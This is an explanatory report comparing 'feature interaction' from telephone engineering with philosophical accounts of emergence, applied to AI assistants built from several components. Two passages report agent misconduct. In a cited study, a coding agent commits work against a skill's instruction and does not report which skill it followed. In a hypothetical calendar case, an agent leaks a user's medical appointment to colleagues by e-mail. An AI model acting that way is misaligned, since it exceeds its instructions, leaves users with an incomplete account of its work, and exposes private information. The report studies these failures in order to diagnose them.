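# Emergence or feature interaction: explaining surprising behaviour in AI systems built from several components

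## Feature interactions and AI systems made of several components

In telephone and software engineering, a feature interaction is a change in the behaviour of one part of a system, or of the whole system, that appears only when engineers combine the parts. It can happen even when every part passes its own tests. AI products increasingly consist of separate parts too, such as a language model that writes the replies, a memory, tools like web search, programs that estimate something about the user, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. These products sometimes do things that nobody designed any part to do, and developers often call that behaviour emergent. Feature interaction is an older and plainer description of what may be the same events, and a developer who accepts it will have different work to do next.

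### Call waiting and call forwarding

The standard example of feature interaction comes from the telephone. Call waiting plays a tone when someone rings a person who is already on the phone, and lets that person put the first caller on hold to talk to the second. Call forwarding on busy sends an incoming call to another number if the line is engaged. Each feature works well alone, but a subscriber who has both has given the exchange incompatible instructions for a call that arrives mid-conversation. *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), points out that forwarding the call defeats call waiting and keeping it on the line defeats call forwarding, so the user is disappointed either way.

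Neither feature contains a bug. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, explain that the conflict can arise because engineers design and test the features independently. A test of call waiting on a line without forwarding will pass. Someone has to decide which feature runs first when the two are combined, and write that decision down. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, a manual for current mobile-network software, specifies that forwarding on busy must run after call waiting, because call waiting may itself return the "busy" response that triggers forwarding.

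Cases with more than one subscriber are harder to spot. Suppose Alice has a screening feature that blocks calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice rings Bob while he is on another call, the network has to either bypass her screening by connecting her to Carol or fail to forward the call as Bob asked. Calder and colleagues note that features like these may switch on at different stages of a call and in different places in the network, so it is possible that no single engineer ever sees both.

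### Components, features and interactions

A component is a separately designed or trained part of a system. Telephone engineers use "feature" to mean a component that adds something to a core that already works. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever method engineers use to combine them. Composite behaviour is what the assembled system does, as opposed to what each component does when tested alone.

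Zave defines a feature interaction broadly, as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining what the system does. Some of the formal methods that Calder and colleagues survey use a narrower test, which picks out conflicts. Each feature has a property that it ought to guarantee, p1 for F1 and p2 for F2. The features conflict if B + F1 satisfies p1 and B + F2 satisfies p2, but B + F1 + F2 does not satisfy both. With call waiting, p1 is roughly "a call that arrives during another call produces a tone on this line", and with forwarding, p2 is "a call that arrives during another call goes to the other number". The same call cannot do both, so the two features conflict. The test requires somebody to be able to state p1 and p2, which becomes difficult with AI components.

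Many feature interactions are desirable. Zave says that this "cannot be overemphasized" and complains that most of the literature assumes the opposite. One of her examples is a phone system with several possible treatments for a busy line (forward the call, offer voice mail, retry later), each with a priority, and a rule that only the highest-priority treatment applies. A lower-priority treatment then doesn't behave as described. The engineers intended this, because the rule lets them add a new treatment without rewriting the old ones. Other interactions are good or bad depending on the circumstances. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary, her calls should follow him. If Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, her calls wrongly go to Bob's secretary.

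Statisticians use "interaction" in a different sense, for cases where the effect of two factors together differs from what their separate effects predict. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) distinguishes several types. Suppose that an assistant gets 40% of its answers wrong, that adding either a memory or a search tool alone reduces this to 20%, and that adding both reduces it to 10%. The components interact on an additive scale, because summing the two 20-point reductions predicts no errors, but not on a multiplicative scale, because halving the error rate twice predicts exactly 10%. A feature interaction such as the conflict between call waiting and call forwarding doesn't depend on a choice of scale.

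In work on interpreting machine-learning models, meanwhile, a "feature" is an input to the model, such as a word or a patient's age. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) use "feature interaction" for inputs that jointly influence a prediction, as the words "not" and "good" might in a film review. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, an essay on systems that combine several trained models, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) also warn readers against confusing the two senses.

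### Why telephone networks met the problem first

Telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches. They were often optional, so the combination differed from one subscriber's line to the next, but all of them modified the same basic service, a live conversation between people. *Distributed Feature Composition*, a project history, says that Zave and her collaborator Michael Jackson became interested in the resulting problem in 1982. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network*, a 1989 Bell Labs paper, called deciding how a new feature should interact with the existing ones "a significant task". Competition made the problem worse, because the industry wanted many suppliers to add features quickly to a shared network. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) called feature interaction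 a major roadblock to that plan.

The shared service also had few signals. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, describes the "flash", a brief press of the hook on which the receiver rests. Depending on the context, a flash could mean "give me a dial tone", "add this person to the call", "switch to the caller on hold" or "drop the last person I added". Call waiting and three-way calling both relied on it, and the network usually resolved the ambiguity by switching one of them off. Griffeth also counted the interactions between pairs of eight common features. Of the 28 pairs, 20 had interactions that engineers had already written into specifications, 37 interactions in all. The specifications included interactions that the system was required to have, so 37 is not a count of faults, but it shows how little of a feature's behaviour its own description covered. The count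 also covers only pairs, while eight features that a subscriber can switch on or off allow 256 combinations.

Feature interactions also occur outside telephone systems. Calder and colleagues expected them wherever independently developed software has to work together, and they repeat a well-known example from cars. A thief strikes the front of a parked car, the crash-safety feature registers the blow as an accident, and all the doors unlock.

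Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, have recently come to operate in conditions much like those of the telephone industry. Users extend them with "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. These skills come from employers, colleagues, strangers and bulk collections, and all modify the same underlying agent. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills the agent Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four skills sits beside another that does the same job. One skill they tested, "checkpoint", contained instructions to save a handoff note and not to commit anything to the project's version history. The agent followed these instructions when "checkpoint" was the only skill present. When the experimenters added a similar skill, the agent followed that one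 instead, committed the work, and did not mention in its reply which skill it had used. Both runs completed the task, so a test of task completion would not detect the difference. Yan and colleagues cite the feature-interaction literature and identify one new element, which is that the language model chooses a skill from short descriptions in ordinary prose, whereas a fixed program decided which feature ran in a telephone network.

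### One message through an assistant

A present-day AI assistant is a language model plus everything around it, which engineers call the agent harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six components. One turns outside events into something the model can read, one assembles the model's input, one runs the loop of steps, one carries out actions, one stores state, and one checks and restrains the other five. In each step, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the system observes, may retrieve something from memory, runs the model, and then acts.

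OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for take-out food from somewhere that is still open tonight. The memory system is one of at least two components that may have run before the message arrives. A background process reads the user's past chats and writes a summary for use in later conversations. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected applications such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

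The other is a state tracker, a component that keeps a running estimate of something and passes it on. ChatGPT has one that estimates a user's age from behaviour over weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of its inputs, including the age of the account, the hours at which the user is active, and the age the user has stated. If the estimate is below 18, the account moves automatically to a version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that this version handles topics such as self-harm and violence under stricter rules and can steer a homework question, such as one about algebra, towards guided study instead of an answer.

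When the user's message arrives, the harness builds the model's input. Guo and colleagues list what this may include: instructions, memory records, descriptions of the available tools, the state of the task, and the message itself. The language model (called the language generator when discussing its role among other components) reads this input and produces a request to search the web. The harness checks the request, runs the search, and returns the results to the generator as more text. The generator then writes a reply, and in many systems a filter, often another model, screens it before the user sees it.

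The components interact in three places along this route. One is the model's input, where memories, search results and instructions are combined as text. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the output of one tool can therefore influence everything the model does afterwards. Kästner and colleagues describe a smaller example from ordinary software, involving two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag.

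Components also share state. For example, the memory process may write a note in one chat that the generator reads months later. They share control too, since the age estimate determines which rules apply and the generator's output determines which tool runs.

In OpenAI's example of the take-out request going wrong, the user had once said they were in Singapore. The trip had ended, but the assistant still listed places open there at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. Most of this failure was in the memory, although it looks like a failure of the combination. The stored note was out of date, and anyone who read the memory by itself could have seen that. The search and the writing were fine for the input they received.

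Doshi and colleagues invented a cleaner case to motivate their work. A calendar agent has three tools: one lists events, one changes them, and one sends e-mail. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent sends the user's colleagues an e-mail that reveals the reason. The listing tool is supposed to return the titles of events, and the e-mail tool is supposed to send the text it receives. The leak arises from the combination of both tools and the generator between them. Zave describes a similar telephone-era case, in which Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his address. When she replies, his holiday auto-reply answers her from his real address.

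### A component without a specification

An important difference between the calendar agent and Bob's e-mail is that the agent's generator acquired its behaviour through training, much of which nobody specified. People wrote the rules for Bob's auto-reply and could say exactly what it should do with each message.

A specification defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. Kästner and colleagues contrast trained components with a program that computes income tax in three steps: adjusted income, deductions, and the printed return. Each step is right or wrong for the numbers it receives, so if the return is wrong, a developer can check the steps in turn to find the faulty one. Developers use machine learning largely where they cannot write a specification. They expect the trained component to be wrong some of the time, and they measure how often it is right on a set of examples. A generator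 that does well on 95% of test questions is not supposed to guarantee any property p on every input, and one cannot tell from its score which answers will change when a memory component adds two paragraphs to the input.

Without a full specification, it is harder to claim that "each component works alone", which the idea of a feature interaction assumes. The calendar agent's generator, for example, wrote a polite and accurate e-mail that included a medical detail. It failed only if it was required to leave that detail out, and that requirement may exist only because someone thought of the leak. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, as Kästner and colleagues note, since most programs have informal and partial specifications. But a program's developers can usually supply the missing part when a dispute arises, and for a trained model there may be nobody who can.

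### What hangs on the label

Developers can test whether a surprise is a feature interaction. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) divides the test into checking whether the effect requires several features together, which features those are, and how much responsibility each one bears. For the calendar agent, a developer could hide the event titles from the generator and see whether the leak stops. Identifying an interaction also gives developers something to repair. Doshi and colleagues propose a rule, enforced outside the model, that keeps private details out of any e-mail to people who were not invited to the event, and it would work even if nobody understood why the generator included the detail.

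A developer who calls the same leak emergent may stop investigating, because the word suggests that the behaviour belongs to the system as a whole and not to any particular component or supplier. This matters commercially as well as technically. In 2002, Calder and colleagues asked who should be responsible when services from several companies conflict: the providers, the vendors, the network operator or the users themselves. The same question applies to an assistant with third-party tools and skills.

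But people who call a behaviour "emergent" can still look for its cause, and many do. Kästner and colleagues treat "emergent properties" as the systems engineers' name for the pattern that software engineers call feature interaction. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) defines a feature interaction as new behaviour that "emerges" when features are combined. Its example is a mail program that receives an encrypted message and forwards it in plain text. The label "feature interaction" can also mislead. Someone who looks for a faulty combination behind the Singapore reply will waste time that they should have spent on the memory. And if the cause is how a trained generator responds to a certain mixture of text, finding it may not lead to a reliable fix. How much the word "emergent" hinders an explanation therefore depends on what the speaker means by it, and some definitions are compatible with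 tracing every step.

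## What would make a surprise emergent

The broadest definition of emergence covers nearly everything a machine does. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, calls a property emergent if a system has it and none of its basic elements does. A clock's ability to tell the time is then emergent, because no gear can tell the time. Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence and thinks it is too broad. Being a circle counts as emergent, for example, since a single point has no shape. But anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle. Philosophers call a property "resultant" if one can predict and explain it from the parts in this way.

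The conflict between call waiting and call forwarding is resultant too, since anyone can deduce it from the two feature descriptions. A developer who calls an assistant's behaviour emergent presumably means more than that, but philosophers and engineers disagree about what else the word should mean.

### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) adds a condition on how the whole is derived from the parts. Suppose a system is made of small parts, and a rule determines how each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system, such as "the pattern is still growing", consists entirely of the states of its parts. That state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside later, and any random events. Simulation means applying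 the rule step by step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to predict. By contrast, a formula for the height of a falling stone gives its height at the tenth second without calculating its height at the first nine.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Some patterns are easy to predict. The "glider" has five live cells, runs through a cycle of four shapes, and moves one cell diagonally per cycle, so on an empty grid anyone can say where it will be after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. Does it grow for ever? As far as anyone knows, Bedau writes, the only way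 to find out is to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

This kind of emergence can occur even when we know the parts and the rule completely. Bedau insists that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the same steps, only faster, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human ignorance or slowness.

Weak emergence is less helpful for AI assistants, because it applies too easily. In general, the only way to find out exactly what a language model will reply is to run it, even if it has no memory or tools. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish a surprise that comes from combining the components from one that the generator would have produced anyway. Whether the condition is met also depends on the question. It may take a run to discover whether the calendar agent will reveal the medical appointment in a particular e-mail. But a diagram of the system is enough to show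 that it could, since event titles go into the generator, e-mails come out, and nothing in between removes private details.

### Strong emergence

Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. Bedau discusses Timothy O'Connor's version, in which a strongly emergent property depends on the parts, belongs to none of them, is more than a matter of their structure, and acts directly on them with an influence that doesn't reduce to theirs. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the low level. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" differently from Bedau, for phenomena that are merely unexpected given the low-level principles, so a writer who calls something weakly emergent may mean only that it was a surprise.

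Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same two scientists, Polanyi and Sperry, whose papers were about 25 years old when he wrote. Whatever its merits for the mind, there is little reason to invoke strong emergence for software. Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, argue that a program's output is already implicit in its instructions and input, just as Pythagoras' theorem is implicit in Euclid's axioms, so running the program can't create a new causal law. They limit the argument to machines that don't interact with the outside world while they run. An AI assistant does, through messages and search results, but a developer can in principle record those, along with the random numbers it uses, and count them all as input.

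### Fromm's types

Fromm classifies emergence by feedback, mainly by whether the behaviour of the whole affects the parts. In Type I it does not. Type Ia, "simple intentional" emergence, is the intended function of a clock or an ordinary program. Type Ib, "simple unintentional" emergence, includes the pressure of a gas and the slope of a sandpile, which a single particle cannot have. Type II adds feedback from the whole to the parts. This feedback can be stabilising, as when birds adjust their flight to the flock they form, or destabilising, as when people buy shares because others are buying them. Type III combines several feedback loops, and Type IV is strong emergence. Fromm equates Type II with Bedau's weak emergence, but the two do not match exactly, because he puts the patterns of the Game of Life under Type III.

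He also calls unexpected faults in hardware and software "a special, undesirable form of emergence", without assigning them a type. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply his scheme to groups of AI agents and classify the faults of technical systems as simple unintentional emergence. One of their examples is a watch with a broken part. This is a very broad use of the word. A broken spring is a defect in one component, which anyone could find by examining the spring. If the resulting failure is emergent, the term no longer separates faults in parts from faults in combinations. Darius and colleagues also write that simple unintentional emergence involves passive components, such as water molecules, and cannot occur among interacting agents. Taken literally, the two statements imply that systems of interacting agents have no technical faults.

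Fromm's question about feedback is still worth asking about an AI product. ChatGPT's memory process writes a summary that influences later conversations, which the process will then read. An error in the summary could grow over months, and a test of one conversation would not reveal it. Darius and colleagues describe a similar loop on a larger scale, in which developers train models on web pages written by other models, nobody corrects the errors, and both the models and the web get worse.

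### New descriptive categories

As Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère report in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, the AI researcher Luc Steels proposed that a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires new categories that are not needed to describe the components. His example was a robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. When both operate at once, the robot travels along a wall at an even distance. Neither behaviour senses or uses the category "equal distance from the wall", so Steels called the wall-following emergent.

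In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues offer engineers a similar definition. A phenomenon of the whole is emergent if it is of a new kind, meaning that the concepts that explain it do not exist in the world of the isolated parts. One of their examples, deadlock in a seat-reservation system, is also a feature interaction. Processes of type A lock the payment records and then the seats, while processes of type B lock the seats and then the payment records. Several processes of the same type can run together without trouble. But if an A process takes the payment lock just as a B process takes the seat lock, each waits for ever for the other to finish. Although computer scientists could fully explain deadlock by around 1970, Kopetz and colleagues call it emergent because a single process running alone never halts for ever.

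But whether a concept is new depends on how one describes the parts. Each reservation process already contains an instruction to wait until a lock is free, so its programmer could easily think of "waits for ever". Similarly, "reveals private information" is a new category if the manual for the calendar agent's e-mail tool describes the tool only as sending text, but not if it mentions confidentiality. Kopetz and colleagues want a definition that doesn't depend on the observer, but they accept that the observer's purpose determines the levels of a hierarchy when it consists of products of the human mind. Software is arguably such a hierarchy.

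### Design, observation and surprise

Ronald and colleagues disagreed with Steels about the robot. They worked in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in computers and robots, and they thought that their colleagues were using "emergent" to avoid explaining things. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, they wrote, the programmer prepares for overtime with the debugger. When a society of simulated creatures does, researchers may write down "emergent behavior" and move on. In 1999 they proposed a test with three conditions:

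- Design: someone has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows this design describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are different languages, and it is not obvious to the observer how the interactions in L1 cause the behaviour in L2.

The designer and the observer can be the same person. Since people are easily surprised, what matters is how long the surprise lasts, or how hard the observer has to work to get from L1 to L2.

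Langton's ant passes this test. The ant is a simulated insect that moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and if it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. L1 consists of this rule alone. In L2, which covers tens of thousands of moves, the ant eventually builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The highway surprises even an observer who knows the rule perfectly. Bedau's definition gives a more mixed result. Predicting the start of the highway seems to require simulation, but once the pattern repeats, the rest is as easy to predict as the path of a glider.

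Flocking once passed this test but arguably no longer does. Each simulated bird follows three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, steer towards their average heading, and steer towards their average position. Described in L2, the flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and reunites on the other side. Ronald and colleagues write that this was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987. By the late 1990s the technique was so common in computer graphics that it no longer surprised anyone, and they thought one could now withdraw the label, even though the rules and the flock had not changed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) still lists flocking as emergent because its definition doesn't depend on surprise.

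The wall-following robot fails the test. Ronald and colleagues agree with Steels that the two languages differ, but an observer who knows that the robot seeks walls and avoids obstacles can readily deduce that it will follow a wall. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) later applied the test to robots that acquire their behaviour through a process modelled on Darwinian evolution. They listed wall-following among these behaviours and judged the result emergent, because the engineer cannot fully explain how an evolved robot produces its behaviour. Two robots could therefore follow the same wall in the same way and receive opposite verdicts, because the test measures how well people understand a system.

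Neural networks that classify patterns also pass the test for emergence. Ronald and Sipper give an invented example in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*. A face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer works out that the lighting is to blame. That explains the failure in L2, but there is no explanation in L1, the language of neurons and connection strengths, and the only remedy is to retrain the network on site. So a failure can be emergent in this sense even when its cause is known and it can be repaired. Ronald and Sipper recommend a stricter review of testing before a product goes on sale if its behaviour is judged emergent.

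Whether an AI assistant's behaviour meets the surprise condition depends on the choice of L1. If L1 describes the calendar agent's tools and the text passed between them, the leak fails the condition about as quickly as the robot did. If L1 describes the generator's numerical weights, the leak meets the condition, but so does every correct reply the agent has written.

### Whose surprise counts

Kopetz and colleagues object that a test like this makes emergence depend on the observer as well as the system, so two people who know different amounts will classify the same event differently. Bedau leaves surprise out of his classification because it is subjective. The test also creates an awkward incentive for companies, because the less a company understands its product, the stronger its claim that a surprising behaviour is emergent.

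Ronald and colleagues give a partial answer by requiring their observer to know the design completely, so the surprise of a customer or a journalist doesn't count. They also argue that an observer is unavoidable for artificial systems because people build them in order to watch them. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, go further and make the observer an explicit part of the definition by defining emergence as a kind of detection.

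Definitions that leave out surprise do not entirely escape the problem. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, from Wilson and others, that Bedau's account is still about knowledge because it rests on what one cannot derive. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, replies that the complexity is in the network of causes itself and would exist even if nobody were looking. Whether a shortcut exists does seem to be a fact about the system, but a developer explaining an incident usually knows only that nobody has found one.

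The most useful suggestion for engineers is probably one that Ronald and colleagues draw from Peter Cariani's earlier work. An author who wants to claim emergence should write down what they expect before running the system. "Nobody who had read the design documents and the test results predicted this" is a claim about particular people at a particular time. Others can check it against the record, and it stays true even if someone explains the behaviour a year later.

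### How emergence relates to feature interaction

Many systems engineers treat emergence and feature interaction as the same thing, as do Kästner and colleagues. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby lists feature interaction in telephone systems as an example of emergent misbehaviour, along with power blackouts and a mid-air collision. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that one can't deduce from the single components and that arises through their interaction. By that definition, most feature interactions are emergent.

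The converse, that emergent behaviour is always feature interaction, is harder to defend. A flock is many copies of one component, and Langton's ant is a single ant on a grid. An engineer can switch off call forwarding and see whether the problem goes away, but removing one bird from a flock reveals very little. Equating the two terms works best for systems with a few unlike parts, which include most AI assistants.

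John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspects that emergence in engineering is "more glitter than substance". He points out that traffic jams look emergent until one adds a rule to the model that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. More sophisticated models even predict "phantom" jams, which form with no obstruction. In his view, a quality is emergent only until someone learns to explain it, when it becomes resultant, so weak emergence reflects weak theories. He concedes that in a sufficiently complicated system it may be useful to treat emergent failures as different in kind from ordinary ones.

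Rushby traces emergent misbehaviour to ignorance. Engineers analyse simplified descriptions of a system, so they may not know all the requirements that will turn out to matter, everything each component can do, or all the ways the components interact. He also gives a formal argument about components that pass verification in pairs but fail as a trio. His account based on ignorance is more practical than most, because each kind of ignorance suggests somewhere to look. It is less good at explaining why people keep using high-level descriptions even after the behaviour they describe has been explained. For example, Rushby mentions that engineers still use Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, although statistical physics explained it long ago.

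Those who regard emergence as a distinct kind of phenomenon start from examples like Boyle's law. Krakauer and colleagues say that any claim of emergence needs, at a minimum, a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics is such a description, because it replaces the position and momentum of every molecule with a few bulk quantities. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of the transistor, whose effect depends on impurity atoms in a crystal. The exact arrangement of these atoms is probably different in each of the millions of transistors on a chip, but a circuit designer can ignore this as long as every transistor meets its specification. On this view, a phenomenon can still be emergent after it has been explained. The disagreement with Rushby is partly about what the word "emergent" means, since nobody disputes that deadlock now has a full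 explanation.

Treating emergence as a distinct kind of phenomenon at least gives a developer something to demonstrate. For example, someone who says that an assistant has developed an emergent "mood" should be able to name a few quantities that predict its later behaviour without using the full log of its inputs.

### Emergent abilities and learned behaviour

Writers on language models use "emergent" in two further ways, and both usually concern a single model. Krakauer and colleagues trace one of them to a 2022 paper by Wei and others, who called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not predict it. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A follow-up study found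 that for some abilities, scoring the answers on a more continuous scale turns the jump into a gradual improvement, though other researchers doubt how general this is.

The other use is for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, such as analogical or legal reasoning. Krakauer and colleagues think more familiar words, such as "learning", describe most of these cases adequately. They distinguish systems whose structure comes from many simple parts obeying simple rules, such as a gas, from systems that absorb structure from a complicated environment. A language model absorbs it from vast amounts of human text, so an impressive ability is not enough to show emergence. One would also have to show how the model's internal workings reorganise the problem into something simpler.

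A developer can't tell from either use of "emergent" whether a surprise came from combining components. Suppose a company puts a larger generator into the calendar agent, and the agent starts explaining to colleagues why it is moving a meeting. The ability to write a helpful explanation may be emergent in Wei's sense, but the explanation can leak event titles only because another component passed them to the generator.

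### A working classification

The classification below was made for this report. Three of its classes come from Rushby's kinds of ignorance. The fourth is for emergence in a strict sense and covers cases that don't fit the other three.

- An unstated requirement: the components and the connections between them work as intended, and the result breaks a rule that nobody had written down. The calendar agent is an example. Rushby cites a similar point by Black and Koopman about cars, which is that the word "collision" means nothing to the brakes, the steering or the accelerator, so a rule against collisions has to come from someone thinking about the whole car.
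- An unknown behaviour of one component: a component does something that its developers didn't know about, and would do it without the others. The memory that still placed a user in Singapore after the trip had ended belongs here, and so does the face scanner at city hall.
- An unforeseen interaction: the requirements exist, each component meets its own, and a particular combination breaks one of them. Examples are deadlock and the WordPress plugin that turned the end of a weather tag into a smiley.
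- A residual pattern: the behaviour needs new vocabulary, resists derivation short of simulation, and survives when developers replace components with equivalents.

A surprise can belong to more than one class. The calendar leak involves both an unstated requirement and an interaction. Both are worth recording because they lead to different repairs. A developer can write down the missing requirement and test for it, and can separately stop event titles from reaching e-mails.

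An unknown behaviour of a language generator is hard to tell apart from an interaction, because other components affect the generator mostly through the text they add to its input. If a developer saves that text and gives it to the generator alone, the odd reply will often come back, which makes an interaction look like a quirk of the generator. A better check is to replace the other components with neutral stand-ins, such as an empty memory or a tool that returns plain results. The behaviour belongs to the generator if it persists, and is an interaction if it appears only with the real components.

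The residual class has three conditions because each alone admits too much. If needing new vocabulary were enough, Steels's robot would qualify, even though anyone can deduce its behaviour. Resistance to derivation alone would admit almost any output of a language model. Survival under replacement alone would admit a clock, which keeps time just as well with a new gear of the same size. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* gives the replacement condition some support by describing independence from individual components as a desirable feature of emergent properties. For a language generator, an equivalent replacement would be another model that does about as well on the tests the developers care about. If the behaviour disappears after the swap, it depended on something peculiar to the original model.

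Flocking probably meets all three conditions, so it counts as emergent again even though it is now familiar. Deadlock does not meet all three, because a programmer can see that it is possible by reading the order in which the processes take their locks.

A behaviour will often belong to the residual class only provisionally, since someone may later find a shorter derivation. Rushby would expect the class to empty as theories improve, while Bedau would expect some cases to stay in it permanently. Developers don't need to settle that dispute before they investigate, because they can first check for the other three classes by asking who wrote down the requirement, running the suspect component with stand-ins for the others, and removing the other components one at a time. Until they have made these checks, they know only that the behaviour is unexplained.

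## Finding and resolving interactions from specifications

Engineers can look for some interactions before building the combined system. Using the test for conflicts given earlier, they check whether A alone satisfies P and B alone satisfies Q, but A and B together fail P or Q. With formal methods, they describe the components and their properties in logic or as abstract machines, so a computer can do much of the checking.

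### Two features waiting for the same signal

A state machine lists the situations a feature can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, specify telephone features this way and stack the machines in order of priority. When the subscriber flashes the hook, the event goes to the highest-priority machine, which can act on it or pass it down to the next. The table shows simplified versions of two of their machines for a subscriber called Alice.

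| Feature | State | Effect of a flash |
|---|---|---|
| Call waiting | No second caller | None; the flash passes down |
| Call waiting | One caller connected, another on hold | Swaps the two callers |
| Three-way calling | Ordinary call | Puts the other person on hold and gives Alice a dial tone |
| Three-way calling | Private conversation with the added person | Connects all three people |

Let P be the property that a flash swaps the callers whenever call waiting has a caller on hold. Let Q be the property that a flash connects all three people once Alice has reached the person she wants to add. Each property holds if Alice has only the corresponding feature.

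Suppose she has both features. While talking to Bob, she uses three-way calling to ring Carol. Dave rings while she is speaking privately to Carol, and she accepts his call through call waiting. Both features are now waiting for a flash. If call waiting has the higher priority, it uses the flash to swap callers and three-way calling never receives it, so Q fails. If the priorities are reversed, P fails.

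A program can find this conflict by treating each combination of states, one from each machine, as a single state of a larger machine. It starts with both features idle, follows every possible event, and records which combinations it can reach. It reports a conflict if any reachable combination has both features waiting for the same event. Checking only whether both descriptions mention the flash would produce false alarms, because two features can both use it without ever waiting for it at the same time.

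Alice could not have reached this point on real equipment, because both features need a bridge, a piece of hardware that joins calls, and each subscriber had only one. The same search also detects the conflict over the bridge, because each feature records when it starts using it. A telephone company that solved the shortage by adding a second bridge would then have had to deal with the flash conflict.

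The number of cases to search grows quickly because two features may belong to one subscriber or to two, and may act on incoming or outgoing calls. Braithwaite and Atlee count six arrangements for a typical pair, and eight if one of the features can start a new call. They still thought a complete search was feasible, since call waiting needs only six states per call, but they had not yet automated it. Calder and colleagues later found that only a few formal methods could search every combination of states. The others covered only some combinations, so they could miss conflicts.

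### Stated properties and general symptoms

An analyst can find the flash conflict without writing down P or Q, because two features waiting for the same event is suspicious in any system. Bredereke (1996), in *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification*, calls methods that work this way "general-property" approaches. They need only a description of what the features do, while "specified-property" approaches also need a description of what the features should achieve, and check one against the other. Researchers have looked for general symptoms including deadlock, infinite loops, and events to which the system could respond in two ways.

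Checking for general symptoms does not catch the earlier case, in which Alice's phone blocks calls to Carol and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Alice rings Bob, whose number passes the screening, so the screening feature finishes. Forwarding then connects her to Carol. Nothing deadlocks, and no two features compete for an event. Braithwaite and Atlee catch the fault by having the screening feature set a requirement that any number connected to Alice's phone must have passed the screening. The requirement stays in force for the rest of the call, and forwarding violates it by connecting her to Carol.

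General methods also flag interactions that engineers want. Caller display shows who is calling, and display blocking is designed to prevent that. A search for features that alter information used by other features will report this pair, and a person has to dismiss the report. Bredereke accepts this limitation in *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems* (1996). His criteria catch every interaction as he defines it, but they can also flag things that are not interactions, so engineers have to examine each flagged spot by hand.

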